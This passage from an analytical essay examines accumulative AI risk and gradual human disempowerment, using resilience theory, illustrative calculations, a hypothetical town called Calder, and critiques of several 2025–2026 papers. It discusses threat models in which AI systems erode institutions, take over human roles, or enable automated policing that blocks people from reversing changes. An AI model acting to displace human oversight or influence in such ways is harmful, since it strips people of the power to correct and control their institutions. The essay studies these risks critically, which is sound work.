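Kasirzadeh treats the world as a set of connected subsystems and traces how a disturbance moves through them. A disturbance might start as a bug in one AI model and spread to every service that relies on that model. Its effects can grow because one system's faulty output becomes another's input, and some errors return to the system that produced them. A small disturbance can abruptly change the whole system when it is near a threshold.

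The paper concentrates on three subsystems. In the economy, AI replaces routine mental work, and the gains go mostly to people who already have the resources to adapt, which widens inequality. In politics, governments use AI for surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. The military subsystem is closely tied to both, because military uses of AI affect which technologies get priority and how much power each state has.

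A thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER" combines these harms. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. The scenario is set in 2040, when AI assistants and connected devices are part of almost everything people do. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use household appliances to attack power grids, and small private laboratories use AI to develop pathogens. Nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. A universal basic income has fallen short because of political constraints and corporate resistance to the necessary taxes.

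Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too distrustful to cooperate, which slows efforts to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks also begin to fail. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

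The scenario is good at showing how one harm could make another worse. Distrust matters more during a blackout than on an ordinary day, so assessing disinformation and cyberattacks separately would miss part of the danger. But the scenario is a poor test of the claim that resilience has fallen. Elsewhere Kasirzadeh describes the trigger as a "modest perturbation", and a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents is not modest. It might also devastate a society with trustworthy media and low unemployment. A better test would compare the effects of the same blackout in the scenario's 2040 and in a 2040 without the earlier harms, or would start with a blackout in one city.

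### What "resilience" means in the argument

Kasirzadeh never defines resilience, and different parts of the paper suit different definitions.

The central claim depends on basin size, because a modest shock can cause a lasting collapse only if society has a threshold and is already close to it. Kasirzadeh writes of "critical thresholds" and shrinking "safety margins". Return speed seems to underlie a graph in which the accumulative path zigzags upwards. Kasirzadeh explains in a footnote that the zigzag represents possible local recoveries while the system becomes more fragile overall. The graph therefore uses one line to show both how far society is from normal and how easily it could collapse, although a society can be back to normal and still be fragile. Kasirzadeh also draws on adaptive capacity, writing that the system's "capacity for self-correction diminishes" as harms accumulate,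 so that each new disruption is more likely to reinforce the existing instabilities than to resolve them.

Someone can use all three conceptions in one argument, but they should explain how the conceptions are connected. If self-correction means returning to equilibrium, its decline would show up as slower recoveries. If it means that people notice a problem and change the rules, it might decline while recoveries stay fast, until the existing rules turn out to be inadequate.

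The paper also does not locate the thresholds. A footnote lists what finding one would involve, including historical trends, expert consensus and regular updating, and describes the task as beyond the paper's scope. Another sets aside catastrophe theory, the mathematics of how gradual change can produce sudden transitions, as too technical to apply in detail. These limits are reasonable for a philosophy paper, but they mean that the hypothesis describes a kind of path to collapse without indicating how far along it any society is.

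The word "disruption" is also ambiguous, because it covers both shocks and the erosion that makes them dangerous. Cascade Institute's *Global Systemic Stresses* (2025), a report on global crises generally, distinguishes slow *stresses*, which erode resilience, from fast *triggers*, which set off crises. In Calder, an afternoon without the reconciliation software would be a potential trigger. The clerks' retirement is a stress, and it is unlikely to appear in a list of AI incidents.

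Other writers have taken up the hypothesis without clarifying what resilience means in it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes "gradual or accumulative loss of control" in nearly the same words as Kasirzadeh's definition. In its example, AI displaces so many workers that people cannot afford basic necessities. That could happen steadily, without any threshold or trigger, so the example doesn't depend on the part of the definition about resilience.

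Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, presents a related model in which harms such as disinformation and concentrated wealth make each other worse until together they "cause or constitute a catastrophe". Harms cause a catastrophe when they lead to something else, such as a collapse. If they are bad enough when added up, they constitute a catastrophe themselves, however resilient society was. Bales considers the two models complementary and claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to take seriously.

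### The argument in numbers

A small calculation can show how much of the conclusion each conception supports. Its numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from Kasirzadeh.

Let a society's displacement be 0 when everything works normally. AI causes a shock of 0.1 every year, and between shocks the displacement shrinks at the return rate L, so a fraction e^(−L) of it is left a year later. Just after the nth shock, the displacement is

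d(n) = 0.1 × (1 − e^(−nL)) / (1 − e^(−L))

As n increases, this approaches a peak of 0.1/(1 − e^(−L)). The peak is 0.18 if L is 0.8 and just over 0.30 if L is 0.4.

With return speed alone, the argument does not show that either society collapses. Halving the return rate makes life noticeably worse, because each shock arrives before people have recovered from the previous ones. But the damage never reaches 0.31, however many shocks there are, and it fades once they stop. The slower society is back to within 0.01 of normal in about eight and a half years, and the faster one in less than four.

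If there is a threshold at 0.30, the faster society never reaches it, while the slower one crosses it at the twelfth shock. This version of the argument is the easiest to find evidence for, because anyone can time recoveries. But it depends heavily on where the threshold is. If the threshold were at 0.31, the slower society could go on absorbing the same shocks forever. Evidence that recoveries have slowed therefore doesn't show that collapse is coming unless somebody also knows roughly where the threshold is.

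In the version closest to Kasirzadeh's, the shocks lower the threshold. L stays at 0.8, while the threshold starts at 0.8 and falls by 0.05 with every shock. From the fifth shock onwards, the displacement peaks at 0.18 each time, and 55% of it disappears within a year. The society collapses at the thirteenth shock, when the threshold falls to 0.15. The earlier recoveries would have given no warning, because the return rate was the same throughout.

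A larger trigger would bring the collapse forward. The society would survive a shock three times the usual size if it came eighth in the yearly series, but would collapse if it came ninth. A historian who looked only at the ninth shock would blame the trigger, although the same event a year earlier would have done no lasting harm.

Finally, people can repair the damage to the threshold. In Calder they might train new clerks after each outage. The outcome depends on how much they repair:

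| Repair of the 0.05 that each shock takes off the threshold | Collapse |
|---|---|
| none | at the 13th shock |
| 0.03 every time | at the 31st shock |
| 0.05 after the first shock, then 0.002 less each time | at the 26th shock |
| 0.05 every time | never |

The third row is a crude version of the falling capacity for self-correction. At first it looks like the fourth row. After ten shocks the threshold has dropped by only 0.09, and an inspector might well conclude that repairs were almost keeping up. The losses grow because the ability to repair is declining, so that ability is the most important thing to measure in this version.

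The argument relies mostly on the assumption that shocks lower the threshold faster than people raise it again. Kasirzadeh cites research on many of the individual harms, including work on how people censor themselves when they think someone may be watching, but none of it measures a threshold. Frequent disruptions could even raise the threshold if societies learn from them, as the radiocarbon study of past populations suggests.

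### Recovery between shocks

The calculation overestimates society's resilience in one respect, because it assumes that recovery is equally effective anywhere short of the threshold. In most models of a basin, recovery weakens as the threshold gets closer.

Calder's paper land registry has a return rate of 0.8 and a basin width of 0.8, the same values that the society above had before its threshold started to fall. But if the registry suffers a shock of 0.1 every year, its displacement settles at a peak of 0.28, not 0.18. While the yearly shocks continue, one additional shock of 0.14 would make it fail, though an undisturbed registry could survive a single shock of almost 0.8. If the yearly shocks grow from 0.10 to 0.11, the registry fails without any additional shock, because it cannot recover by 0.11 in a year from any point in its basin. Repeated shocks can therefore cause a collapse even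 if the threshold doesn't move.

Meyer, Hoyer-Leitzel and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying resilience to recurrent ecosystem disturbances using flow-kick dynamics*, developed the general method behind this calculation. A *flow-kick* model alternates sudden disturbances (kicks) with periods of undisturbed recovery (flows). Their main example is a pair of imaginary fish populations. Each has an equilibrium at 100 kilotonnes and collapses if it falls below 20, and both recover from very small disturbances at the same rate. They are therefore equally resilient by either of the usual measures, return rate or distance to the threshold. But one grows faster at every size between 20 and 100 kilotonnes, so it can withstand harvests that would wipe out the other.

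The largest kick that a population can withstand repeatedly depends on how long it has to recover between kicks. Plotted against the length of the recovery period, this limit forms a curve that Meyer and colleagues call a *resilience boundary*. With very long recovery periods, the limit is the distance to the threshold, which is 80 kilotonnes for both populations. With shorter periods the limit is lower, so the distance to the threshold overstates how much repeated disturbance a system can withstand.

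The fishery results also complicate the emphasis on small, frequent harms. A harvest of 12 kilotonnes every three months leaves the faster-growing population stable, at between 73 and 85 kilotonnes. A harvest of 40 kilotonnes every ten months takes the same average of 48 kilotonnes a year, but the population collapses. If society resembles the fishery, a steady stream of minor AI incidents could be safer than the same total harm in a few large ones. The steady stream would still reduce society's ability to withstand other shocks. Under the quarterly harvest, an outside shock of 35 kilotonnes would be fatal if fishing continued afterwards, even though it would leave the population well above 20 kilotonnes. The remedy is to stop fishing for a while. The equivalent for society would be to pause whatever is causing the regular disruptions as soon as a large shock arrives, which is possible only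 if someone has the authority to order it.

### Why the collapse would be permanent

The accumulative hypothesis concerns a collapse from which people never recover, and crossing a threshold does not guarantee that.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity or preventing recovery. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected than any past civilization, so a failure in one sector or region can quickly become global. The example given is the COVID-19 pandemic, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

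This is a good answer to the question of why a collapse might spread, but not to the question of why it would last. The pandemic is an awkward example here, since most of the disruption it caused to trade and everyday life eventually passed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* has a formula that keeps the two questions apart. The probability of an existential outcome by way of a catastrophe is

p × (1 − Q)

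where p is the probability of the catastrophe and Q is the probability that humanity avoids every existential outcome given that it happens. If p is 20% and Q is 95%, the result is 1%. Doubling p to 40% because the world is so interconnected raises it to 2%. Lowering Q from 95% to 50% raises it to 10%.

Interconnection could also affect Q, because a global collapse would leave no unaffected society to help. Kasirzadeh's reply would be stronger if it made this point. Even so, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a demanding standard for permanence. Neither a failure to recover by a particular date nor a low estimated chance of recovery is enough to make a collapse permanent. Recovery also doesn't have to restore today's institutions; the survivors only need to be able to build some viable civilization. To show that a collapse would be unrecoverable, one must therefore explain why the survivors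 would permanently lose their transformative capacity, which a narrow basin does not explain.

Kasirzadeh mentions in passing a weaker interpretation, "accumulative AI catastrophic risk", which does not claim that the collapse is permanent and so requires only the falling threshold and the trigger. An eighty-year collapse would be terrible enough to justify most of the precautions Kasirzadeh recommends, so defending the stronger version seems to matter little in practice.

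### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. Jedlička argues that both Kasirzadeh's scenario and *gradual disempowerment*, the loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation, include only positive feedback, which reinforces a change. Without negative feedback, which would counteract the change, they show a society "sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition".

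Jedlička expects opposition to AI because new technologies have provoked opposition before. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, and farm laborers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers whose jobs AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organize than it was for earlier generations. People also respond to what they believe is happening, not only to measurable effects, so if enough of them expect AI to take over, they may restrict it long before it could. Jedlička calls this a *social singularity*, in which the expected arrival of a technological turning point changes society enough to redirect the technology.

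In terms of the calculation, Jedlička's criticism is that Kasirzadeh has left out the repairs. This is overstated, though the omission would be serious, because repairs make the difference between collapse at the thirteenth shock and no collapse. Kasirzadeh describes a capacity for self-correction that diminishes, so it must exist to begin with, and asks in a footnote how to detect the point at which negative feedback can no longer contain a crisis. Kasirzadeh's account of surveillance also includes resistance, which provokes governments into watching people more closely.

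Kasirzadeh and Jedlička mainly disagree about whether resistance helps. Kasirzadeh gives an example in which it backfires, while Jedlička gives examples in which people fought back, though not always with much success. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. Jedlička also warns against survivorship bias, because although societies have often corrected themselves, that doesn't guarantee they could do it when AI systems are cognitively superior to people. This is fairly close to Kasirzadeh's view that the capacity for self-correction could decline.

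Opposition might also cause shocks. Jedlička expects conflict, possibly violent, between people who depend on the AI industry and people it has displaced. Suppose that this conflict raises every yearly shock from 0.1 to 0.15, but also forces governments to restore 0.03 of the threshold each time. The society then collapses at the 27th shock. That is a little sooner than if it had made the same repairs peacefully, but the society lasts more than twice as long as it would have if nobody had objected. A measure of resilience based on calm or steady growth would still count the conflict as a loss.

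Jedlička's point about differences between countries deserves more weight than it has received. The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently and are likely to adopt it at different speeds. If their institutions wear down at different rates, they are less likely to be near a threshold at the same time, which makes a worldwide collapse less probable. However, much of this protection would disappear if all three depended on the same few AI systems.

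### Accidents as warnings

Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), uses Kasirzadeh's distinction to explain why a serious but survivable accident might not persuade governments to control AI, as many people hope it would. The paper comments on a model of how humanity might survive AI. In one of the model's survival stories, technical limits stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. In another, people ban the development of dangerous AI, perhaps after an accident.

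Vredenburgh's main example of an accumulative risk is a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. As long as most banks had enough, one that ran short could borrow from another, so there may have been no accident serious enough to prompt stricter rules. Once reserves had fallen far enough, the same kind of shortage could bring down the system.

The society with the falling threshold has the same problem. Its first twelve shocks all look manageable, so records of past recoveries give no warning before the thirteenth causes it to collapse. Vredenburgh suggests testing the system before it fails. Since the 2008 crisis, central banks have used *stress tests* to estimate how banks would cope with a large hypothetical shock. Suppose a regulator in the illustrative society checks every year whether the society could survive a shock of 0.4 instead of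 the usual 0.1. The society would first fail this test after seven shocks, six shocks before the collapse.

Stress tests are hard to apply to society because they need a model of how the system behaves under extreme conditions. Regulators know reasonably well what happens to a bank that cannot pay its creditors, but nobody has a comparable model of public trust. Vredenburgh acknowledges that measuring how vulnerable social systems are to AI will take more work.

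Kasirzadeh considers a similar second objection, that the accumulative model may be too complex and unpredictable to be useful. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage because it directs attention to interactions that simpler models leave out. The paper proposes a network of sector-specific oversight bodies that would share data and watch for accumulating disruptions, along with centralized control of the most advanced AI. Computer simulations would help refine the hypothesis.

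Realism is a fair defense of the model, but it doesn't answer the practical part of the objection. A monitoring body can warn that disruptions are approaching a threshold only if it knows where the threshold is, which the paper leaves open. If monitoring bodies count incidents and time recoveries, they could watch the illustrative society for twelve years and report no change every year. They would do better to measure reserves, such as the number of people who can still do a job without AI, and how much of the damage from the last disruption has been repaired.

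In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) show how hard such changes are to detect, even in a single user. They imagine someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply may be sympathetic and break no rule, but over many conversations the person could become less willing to consider other explanations. A safety test that examines one reply at a time would miss this change.

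Trust is often proposed as a slow variable for society, so this could be one way ordinary use of AI wears society down. However, Li and colleagues present the case as an illustration, not a finding. If a person becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may be the cause, or the person may have turned to it because of the isolation. Li and colleagues also cite studies in which people felt less lonely for a time after using AI companions, and they point out that a later conversation can correct an earlier mistake, so the harm need not accumulate. Finding out whether chatbot use causes harm that accumulates would require following the same people for a long time and comparing them with others.

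### Many small risks and one large one

If warnings are likely to be poor, that may be a reason to act before they arrive. Under the *precautionary principle*, roughly, decision-makers should avoid policies with a high enough likelihood of very serious harm. Vredenburgh doubts that the principle would lead to a ban on risky AI, because its implications depend on whether decision-makers consider one choice or many.

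Suppose a government forbids anything with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe, and a hundred companies each want to introduce an AI system with a 0.1% chance. Every system would be approved, but if the risks are independent, the systems together carry a 9.5% chance of catastrophe, which the government would have forbidden in a single project. The principle leaves open whether to assess the risks separately or together. Vredenburgh is pessimistic about which approach politicians will choose, given how they have responded to climate change.

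Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), whose model in *AI Survival Stories* Vredenburgh was discussing, agree about the politics but think an ideal decision-maker would do better. They argue that this year's AI development makes next year's more likely, because society comes to depend on the technology and finds it harder to give up. A careful regulator would count that effect. If approving the first company's system would make the other ninety-nine inevitable, the real risk of approving it is 9.5%, not 0.1%. They add that the total risk must at some point rise above whatever level the principle allows, even if it is hard in practice to tell when.

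The first part of this reply is persuasive, and it applies directly to Calder. A bank that lets one clerk go loses very little, but if its competitors must then cut costs to keep up, the first decision has helped cause all the others. The second part is less useful, because if nobody can locate the limit, a regulator has no reason to stop this year rather than next.

Vredenburgh also argues that technical limits on AI would not be enough to keep people safe, since fairly weak systems could do accumulative harm if institutions used them everywhere. Cappelen and colleagues respond that their model already allows for this because it covers very long periods. If weak AI systems led to human extinction over hundreds of years, then by their definition AI had reached a dangerous level of capability. This reading keeps the model consistent but makes it much harder to show that humanity is on the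 safe path. Someone would have to show both that AI cannot become powerful enough for a sudden takeover and that institutions could still recover after centuries of dependence on weaker systems.

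## Arguments that institutions stop serving people without collapsing

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which companies make profits, courts issue judgments and elections take place on schedule, but people have less and less influence over any of it. Nothing has to collapse in this future, whereas the accumulation argument ends in a collapse, after which everyone would know that something had gone wrong.

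### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues call an institution *aligned* to the extent that it gives people what they want. They think economies, states and cultures are fairly well aligned now, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people to work, pay taxes, enforce laws and pass on ideas, so the people who run them have a reason to keep everyone else healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues suspect this dependence does more to keep institutions aligned than deliberate steering does. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

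AI could remove institutions' dependence on people. In the United States, payments for labor have made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so the economy consists mostly of people producing things for other people. If AI does the work, less money goes to workers, and businesses have less reason to make what workers want. Governments would get their taxes from AI profits rather than wages. They could also automate the police and the army, whose members can now refuse an order. Ideas that badly harmed the communities holding them have tended to die out with those communities, but an idea that AI systems spread among themselves would not need human believers.

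This can happen without anyone planning it, because a company that insists on human decisions may lose customers to a faster competitor, and governments face similar pressure from other governments.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when the economy, the state and public opinion influence one another, the influence can do harm as easily as it can correct problems. The state could correct the economy, and public opinion could correct the state, but the tobacco industry, for example, used its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. A correction can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose Calder taxes its AI companies and pays a basic income to everyone who has lost their job. Poverty falls, but citizens now depend on payments from a government that no longer needs their taxes.

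The best evidence that dependence matters comes from *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue. Their governments can be less responsive to citizens because they don't need to tax them, and can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. But Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, although Norwegians also went on working and paying taxes. Slave economies are a different kind of counterexample. They treated people appallingly despite depending heavily on them, since being needed gives people power only if they can withhold what others need from them.

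A rough model with invented numbers shows what is at stake. Suppose Calder's government cares only about its own budget. If it spends g on schools and clinics, its citizens become more productive and pay 2h√g in taxes, where h is how much the economy depends on their work. The government's net gain is

2h√g − g

which is greatest when g = h². If h is 10, the government spends 100. If AI takes over half of what people do and h falls to 5, the government's best choice is to spend 25, even if taxes on AI have made it much richer than before. Voters could still insist on 100. However, 75 of that would now depend on their votes alone, whereas previously the government would have spent all of it out of self-interest.

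### An order that recovers quickly

The fall in spending requires no shock and no threshold, because the equilibrium slides down smoothly as h falls. The new equilibrium can also be very stable. Suppose the government adjusts its spending in proportion to what it would gain from the change:

dg/dt = 20 (h/√g − 1)

Near the equilibrium, the return rate is 0.1 per year when h is 10 and 0.4 when h is 5, so Calder has become four times as resilient as measured by return speed. If protests push spending back up to 100 in the second case, spending starts falling by 10 a year as soon as the protests end. The equilibrium's basin covers every positive level of spending, so no protest of this kind, however large, could move Calder to a different equilibrium.

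Automation might also help Calder handle other shocks. A cyberattack like the one that stopped payments for nine days might stop them for only nine minutes. Nobody would need the older clerks, and parliament would have no emergency decree to vote on. Calder would even meet the standard suggested earlier, which requires elections on schedule and no decree lasting more than ninety days.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay comfortable or become richer while their share of influence shrinks, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Absolute disempowerment could happen if, for example, AI companies outbid people for land and energy. Relative disempowerment is harder to notice because growth is high, crime is low and public services are efficient. Rising wages would not be much reassurance either, because in a simplified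 model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

Calder has lost no return speed. Whether its basin has shrunk depends on how the regime is defined. If the regime is a working payment system and regular elections, the basin may have grown, since fewer people are in a position to disrupt them. If the regime is a state that serves its citizens because it needs them, the feedback that sustained it has gone. Adaptive capacity has fallen, because it is the ability of *people* to change the rules, although an analyst who looked only at how quickly the rules change might conclude that it had risen. Transformative capacity may have fallen furthest. Revolution has always been a last resort, but a government with enough AI might predict and stop unrest before it became serious.

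Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence "effectively irreversible", but that claim needs further argument. The model has no hysteresis, so if h went back up to 10, spending would return to 100. For the loss to be permanent, something would have to prevent people from making themselves necessary again. People might have stopped training for work they expected AI to take over, but a determined country could rebuild those skills in a generation or two. Competition is a bigger obstacle, because a country that gave up AI could fall behind its rivals. Automated policing is the most worrying obstacle, because the government could use it against anyone who tried to reverse the change. Kulveit and colleagues leave open where the thresholds for human influence might lie.

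### Whether adaptation is the problem

Almost every step towards disempowerment consists of somebody adapting. A bank automates to keep up with its competitors. A student gives up accounting because AI will soon do it, and a minister who can no longer follow the law asks an AI system to explain it. Each decision may be sensible, and Calder would probably score well on a survey of how well it was adjusting to AI.

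Diprose (2014), in *Resilience is futile*, makes a similar complaint about resilience in politics generally. Diprose argues that resilience can encourage people to tolerate insecurity and inequality, and to put off more radical demands while they work on changing themselves. Retraining Calder's clerks would be kind, but it would also disperse the people most likely to ask whether the banks should have replaced them.

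But most of the remedies that Kulveit and colleagues propose are adaptations too. They want researchers to track AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, tax AI revenue and restrict AI ownership of assets. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because giving up some of AI's value gives people a reason to evade them. They also suggest faster democratic procedures and AI delegates to represent people's interests.

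These proposals change the rules that the student and the minister adapted themselves to. A reasonable test of any adaptation is whether it leaves people more able to refuse the next change. A basic income that the government can cut at will does badly on this test. Outright ownership of shares in AI companies might do better, though Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy as a warning, since it lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the advantages.

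One of their proposals is "Making institutions more robust to human obsolescence". They presumably mean that institutions should keep serving people who no longer contribute. But an engineer could read it as a request for institutions that work well without people, which is the problem the proposal is meant to solve.

The argument also changes the reason for keeping clerks. If the danger is a long outage, ten clerks who practice once a month are a good precaution. But they have little bargaining power, because the banks can ignore them for the rest of the month. Keeping clerks would protect people's influence only if the banks needed them on ordinary days, which would be far more expensive.

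### Institutions that can no longer change

Hartzog and Silbey (2026), both law professors, use "institutions" in *How AI Destroys Institutions* to mean the shared norms and practices of fields such as law, higher education and journalism. They argue that the great strength of institutions is that they can evolve while people continue to accept them as legitimate. For example, the March of Dimes, an American charity founded to fight polio, turned to preventing birth defects and premature birth after the polio vaccine succeeded.

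Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI damages this ability to evolve in three ways, one of which is the loss of expertise. People lose the skills they hand over to machines, and institutions lose the occasions when one employee teaches a job to the next and both adapt it a little. This can happen even if the AI does the job well.

AI also bypasses decisions that people would otherwise have to think about and defend. If software decides which medical bills an insurer will pay, a patient may learn only that treatment now costs more. The rule is hidden, so nobody can dispute or improve it. People also sometimes need to refuse to follow a rule. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile launch, and the alarm turned out to be false. Hartzog and Silbey doubt that an AI system in his place would have any reason to object.

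Finally, AI isolates people from colleagues they would otherwise have to argue and compromise with. Hartzog and Silbey cite a study of people who had received "workslop", meaning AI output that creates more work than it saves. About half came to see the colleague who sent it as less creative, capable and reliable, and 42% as less trustworthy.

The case about bypassed decisions is the strongest because it would apply even to very accurate AI. The workslop study concerns bad output, which better systems may produce less often. The research cited on lost skills relies partly on workers' own reports of how hard they think. The claim that AI systems rarely generate original ideas is out of date.

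Hartzog and Silbey also consider a proposal by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson to use AI in bureaucracies only where people remain clearly accountable, can check the system and do not lose legitimacy by using it. They reply that such safeguards erode when people are under pressure to save money or finish quickly. That is plausible, but it weakens their claim that the damage follows from the design of AI itself, because a well-funded court under no such pressure might be able to use AI safely.

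Unlike Kulveit and colleagues, they expect institutions to fail, because AI makes them rigid and deprives them of legitimacy, and institutions in that condition "cannot survive". Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. An institution needs legitimacy largely because it needs people to obey, pay and turn up for work. If AI handled enforcement, an institution that everyone despised might last for a very long time, in something like a rigidity trap.

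Hartzog and Silbey give a reason to doubt that a disempowered society would be stable. If nobody is left to notice mistakes and object to them, the society may recover quickly from familiar shocks but fail at the first unfamiliar one, as Calder's automated registry did. The disagreement is about how well AI systems would handle unexpected events. If the systems handled them badly, people might get another chance to take control, provided they still had the skills to do so.

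In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi deny that AI will produce a "truly post-human bureaucracy" that runs without people. They consider large language models a *social technology*, a systematic way of reorganizing relationships among people, like markets and bureaucracies. In their view, someone who consults a model is dealing indirectly with all the people who wrote its training text.

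This doesn't remove the worry, because those writers have no bargaining power. Unlike a clerk, who can quit, an author cannot withdraw a book after a model has been trained on it. An institution could therefore depend entirely on people in Farrell and Shalizi's sense and still have no reason to serve them. Their view is more useful as a reminder to ask which people gain when others lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI may concentrate power among a few people, but they add that much of it could pass to AI systems. Breaking up the largest AI companies might help in the first case but do very little in the second.

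### What has to persist

Thorén and Olsson (2017), in *Is resilience a normative concept?*, define resilience as a system's ability to absorb a disturbance while maintaining its identity, the property that must persist for it to count as the same system. The same events, such as farmers leaving the Four Corners area, can count as resilience or collapse depending on which property someone chooses as the system's identity.

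The choice of what defines a group can have political consequences. Thorén and Olsson discuss the Sámi, an indigenous people of northern Europe, whose access to reindeer pasture has shrunk because of outside economic interests. Their resilience is low if being Sámi is mainly about herding, but high if it is mainly about language, because governments have recognized the Sámi languages and more people are speaking them. A mining company would presumably prefer the definition based on language, since it makes the loss of pasture seem less harmful.

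For an automated Calder in which people are comfortable but have little influence, the choice of I settles the verdict:

| What has to persist | Has Calder persisted? | Difficulty with this choice |
|---|---|---|
| Payments, food, schools and public order | Yes | A competent dictatorship could also provide them |
| Elections and limits on emergency powers | Yes | They can continue after they have stopped affecting decisions |
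| People doing the same jobs as before | No | It would also count harmless automation as a collapse |
| People's power to understand, refuse and reverse decisions | No | Many people had little of this power before AI |

Hartzog and Silbey's answer is close to the last row. They allow an institution to change its purpose, as the March of Dimes did, as long as the change comes from within and people accept it. This is more attractive than a fixed list of functions because few people would want to keep every institution exactly as it is in 2026.

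But acceptance is an unreliable test if AI also shapes what people accept. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture forms people's preferences as well as reflecting them. Citizens who had grown up with AI companions, AI news and AI teachers might sincerely approve of a government that they could not influence. Calder's voters might reject the arrangement in a referendum today but approve it easily in fifty years, and neither result is obviously the right one to follow. Today's voters aren't entitled to fix their descendants' values forever, but there is a good case for letting them insist that their descendants be able to change their minds.

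### Power, values and harmful resilience

Social scientists have long complained that research on resilience hides such choices. Researchers can easily write that "the system adapted" without mentioning who made the decision or who had to move. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Who's got the power?* (2017) summarizes the criticism as a tendency to exclude "power, conflicts and intentional agents". The geographers Muriel Cote and Andrea Nightingale made a similar argument in 2012.

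The choice of indicators can introduce values into a measure of resilience. Thorén and Olsson describe a study of New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina that used 98 variables linked to resilience. Taken together, the variables suggest that a resilient New Orleans would consist of young, healthy, well-educated people who speak English and own a house and a car. A city could raise its score on such a list by driving out its poorest residents.

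The political theorist Mark Neocleous argues that resilience is by definition "against resistance", according to *The contribution of a complex systems-based approach to progressive social resilience*. On this view, people who learn to endure oppression are less likely to fight it. Neocleous has also claimed that resilience serves state control and capitalism, which *Resilience as the policing of critique* calls "somewhat preformulated", partly because no particular set of actors promoted the idea of resilience. His narrower claim about resistance seems right in some cases and wrong in others, such as a strike fund, which makes workers more resilient so that they can resist.

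The criticism also applies to arguments about AI. Kulveit and colleagues write mostly about what "humans" could lose, but people now have very unequal influence. A Calder bank director could lose much of their influence, while a cleaner at the same bank might have none to lose. The cleaner could still lose the protection that comes from being needed, which is a reason to care about the argument but perhaps not to defend the present distribution of power.

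Resilience researchers usually reply that resilience is neither good nor bad in itself, as Carpenter and colleagues did using the examples of turbid lakes and dictatorships. Thorén and Olsson partly agree. They argue that once someone has specified I, whether the system is resilient is a question of fact, but that choosing I involves a value judgment. In their view, some descriptions of a society are more reasonable than others, but science can't determine what is ultimately important about it.

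Cañizares Gaztelu objects in *The Normativity of Resilience* that a concept can express a value without always being good. Efficiency is a value, for example, even though an efficient killing machine is worse than an inefficient one. Resilience also involves maintaining or returning to some standard, which already treats that standard as normal. This plausibly explains why "build resilience" sounds like a goal that needs no defense. But the advice to state the goal separately, and then decide whether to strengthen or reduce resilience, still holds because harmful regimes can be resilient.

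If people are to keep the power to reverse decisions, Calder might want its automated institutions to be *less* resilient. Parliament could pass a law under which every AI system's authority over taxes, benefits or policing expires after five years unless members vote to renew it. The law would make government slower and easier to disrupt, but it would also give people a regular chance to say no without organizing a revolt. Calder has benefited from such a rule before, since its emergency decree ended only because parliament had to vote to extend it.

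## What AI policy documents mean by societal resilience

Whether Calder's expiry law would build or reduce resilience depends on which of many definitions its parliament adopts. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that British searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500% in a year. More than 50 experts gave their views for the article and could not entirely agree on a meaning. To a backup team, the term means restoring a system after an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) has deleted something, which concerns speed of return. To a governance team, it means having proof to show regulators, which may be useful but fits none of the three conceptions of resilience. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to a group of causes that includes AI resilience, so the choice of meaning could affect where a good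 deal of money goes.

### Resist, absorb, recover, adapt

The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, calls a society resilient if it can "resist, absorb, recover from, and adapt to" the damage and disruption that general-purpose AI may cause (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). "Recover" refers to return speed and "adapt" to adaptive capacity. "Absorb" means keeping critical functions going during a shock, which is close to basin size, though the definition doesn't mention a threshold. "Resist" fits less well because it includes making a shock less likely, which reduces how often the ball is pushed without changing the valley.

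The report gives examples of measures for each function. Sorting some of them by conception gives a different arrangement:

| Measure | Function in the report | What it mainly improves |
|---|---|---|
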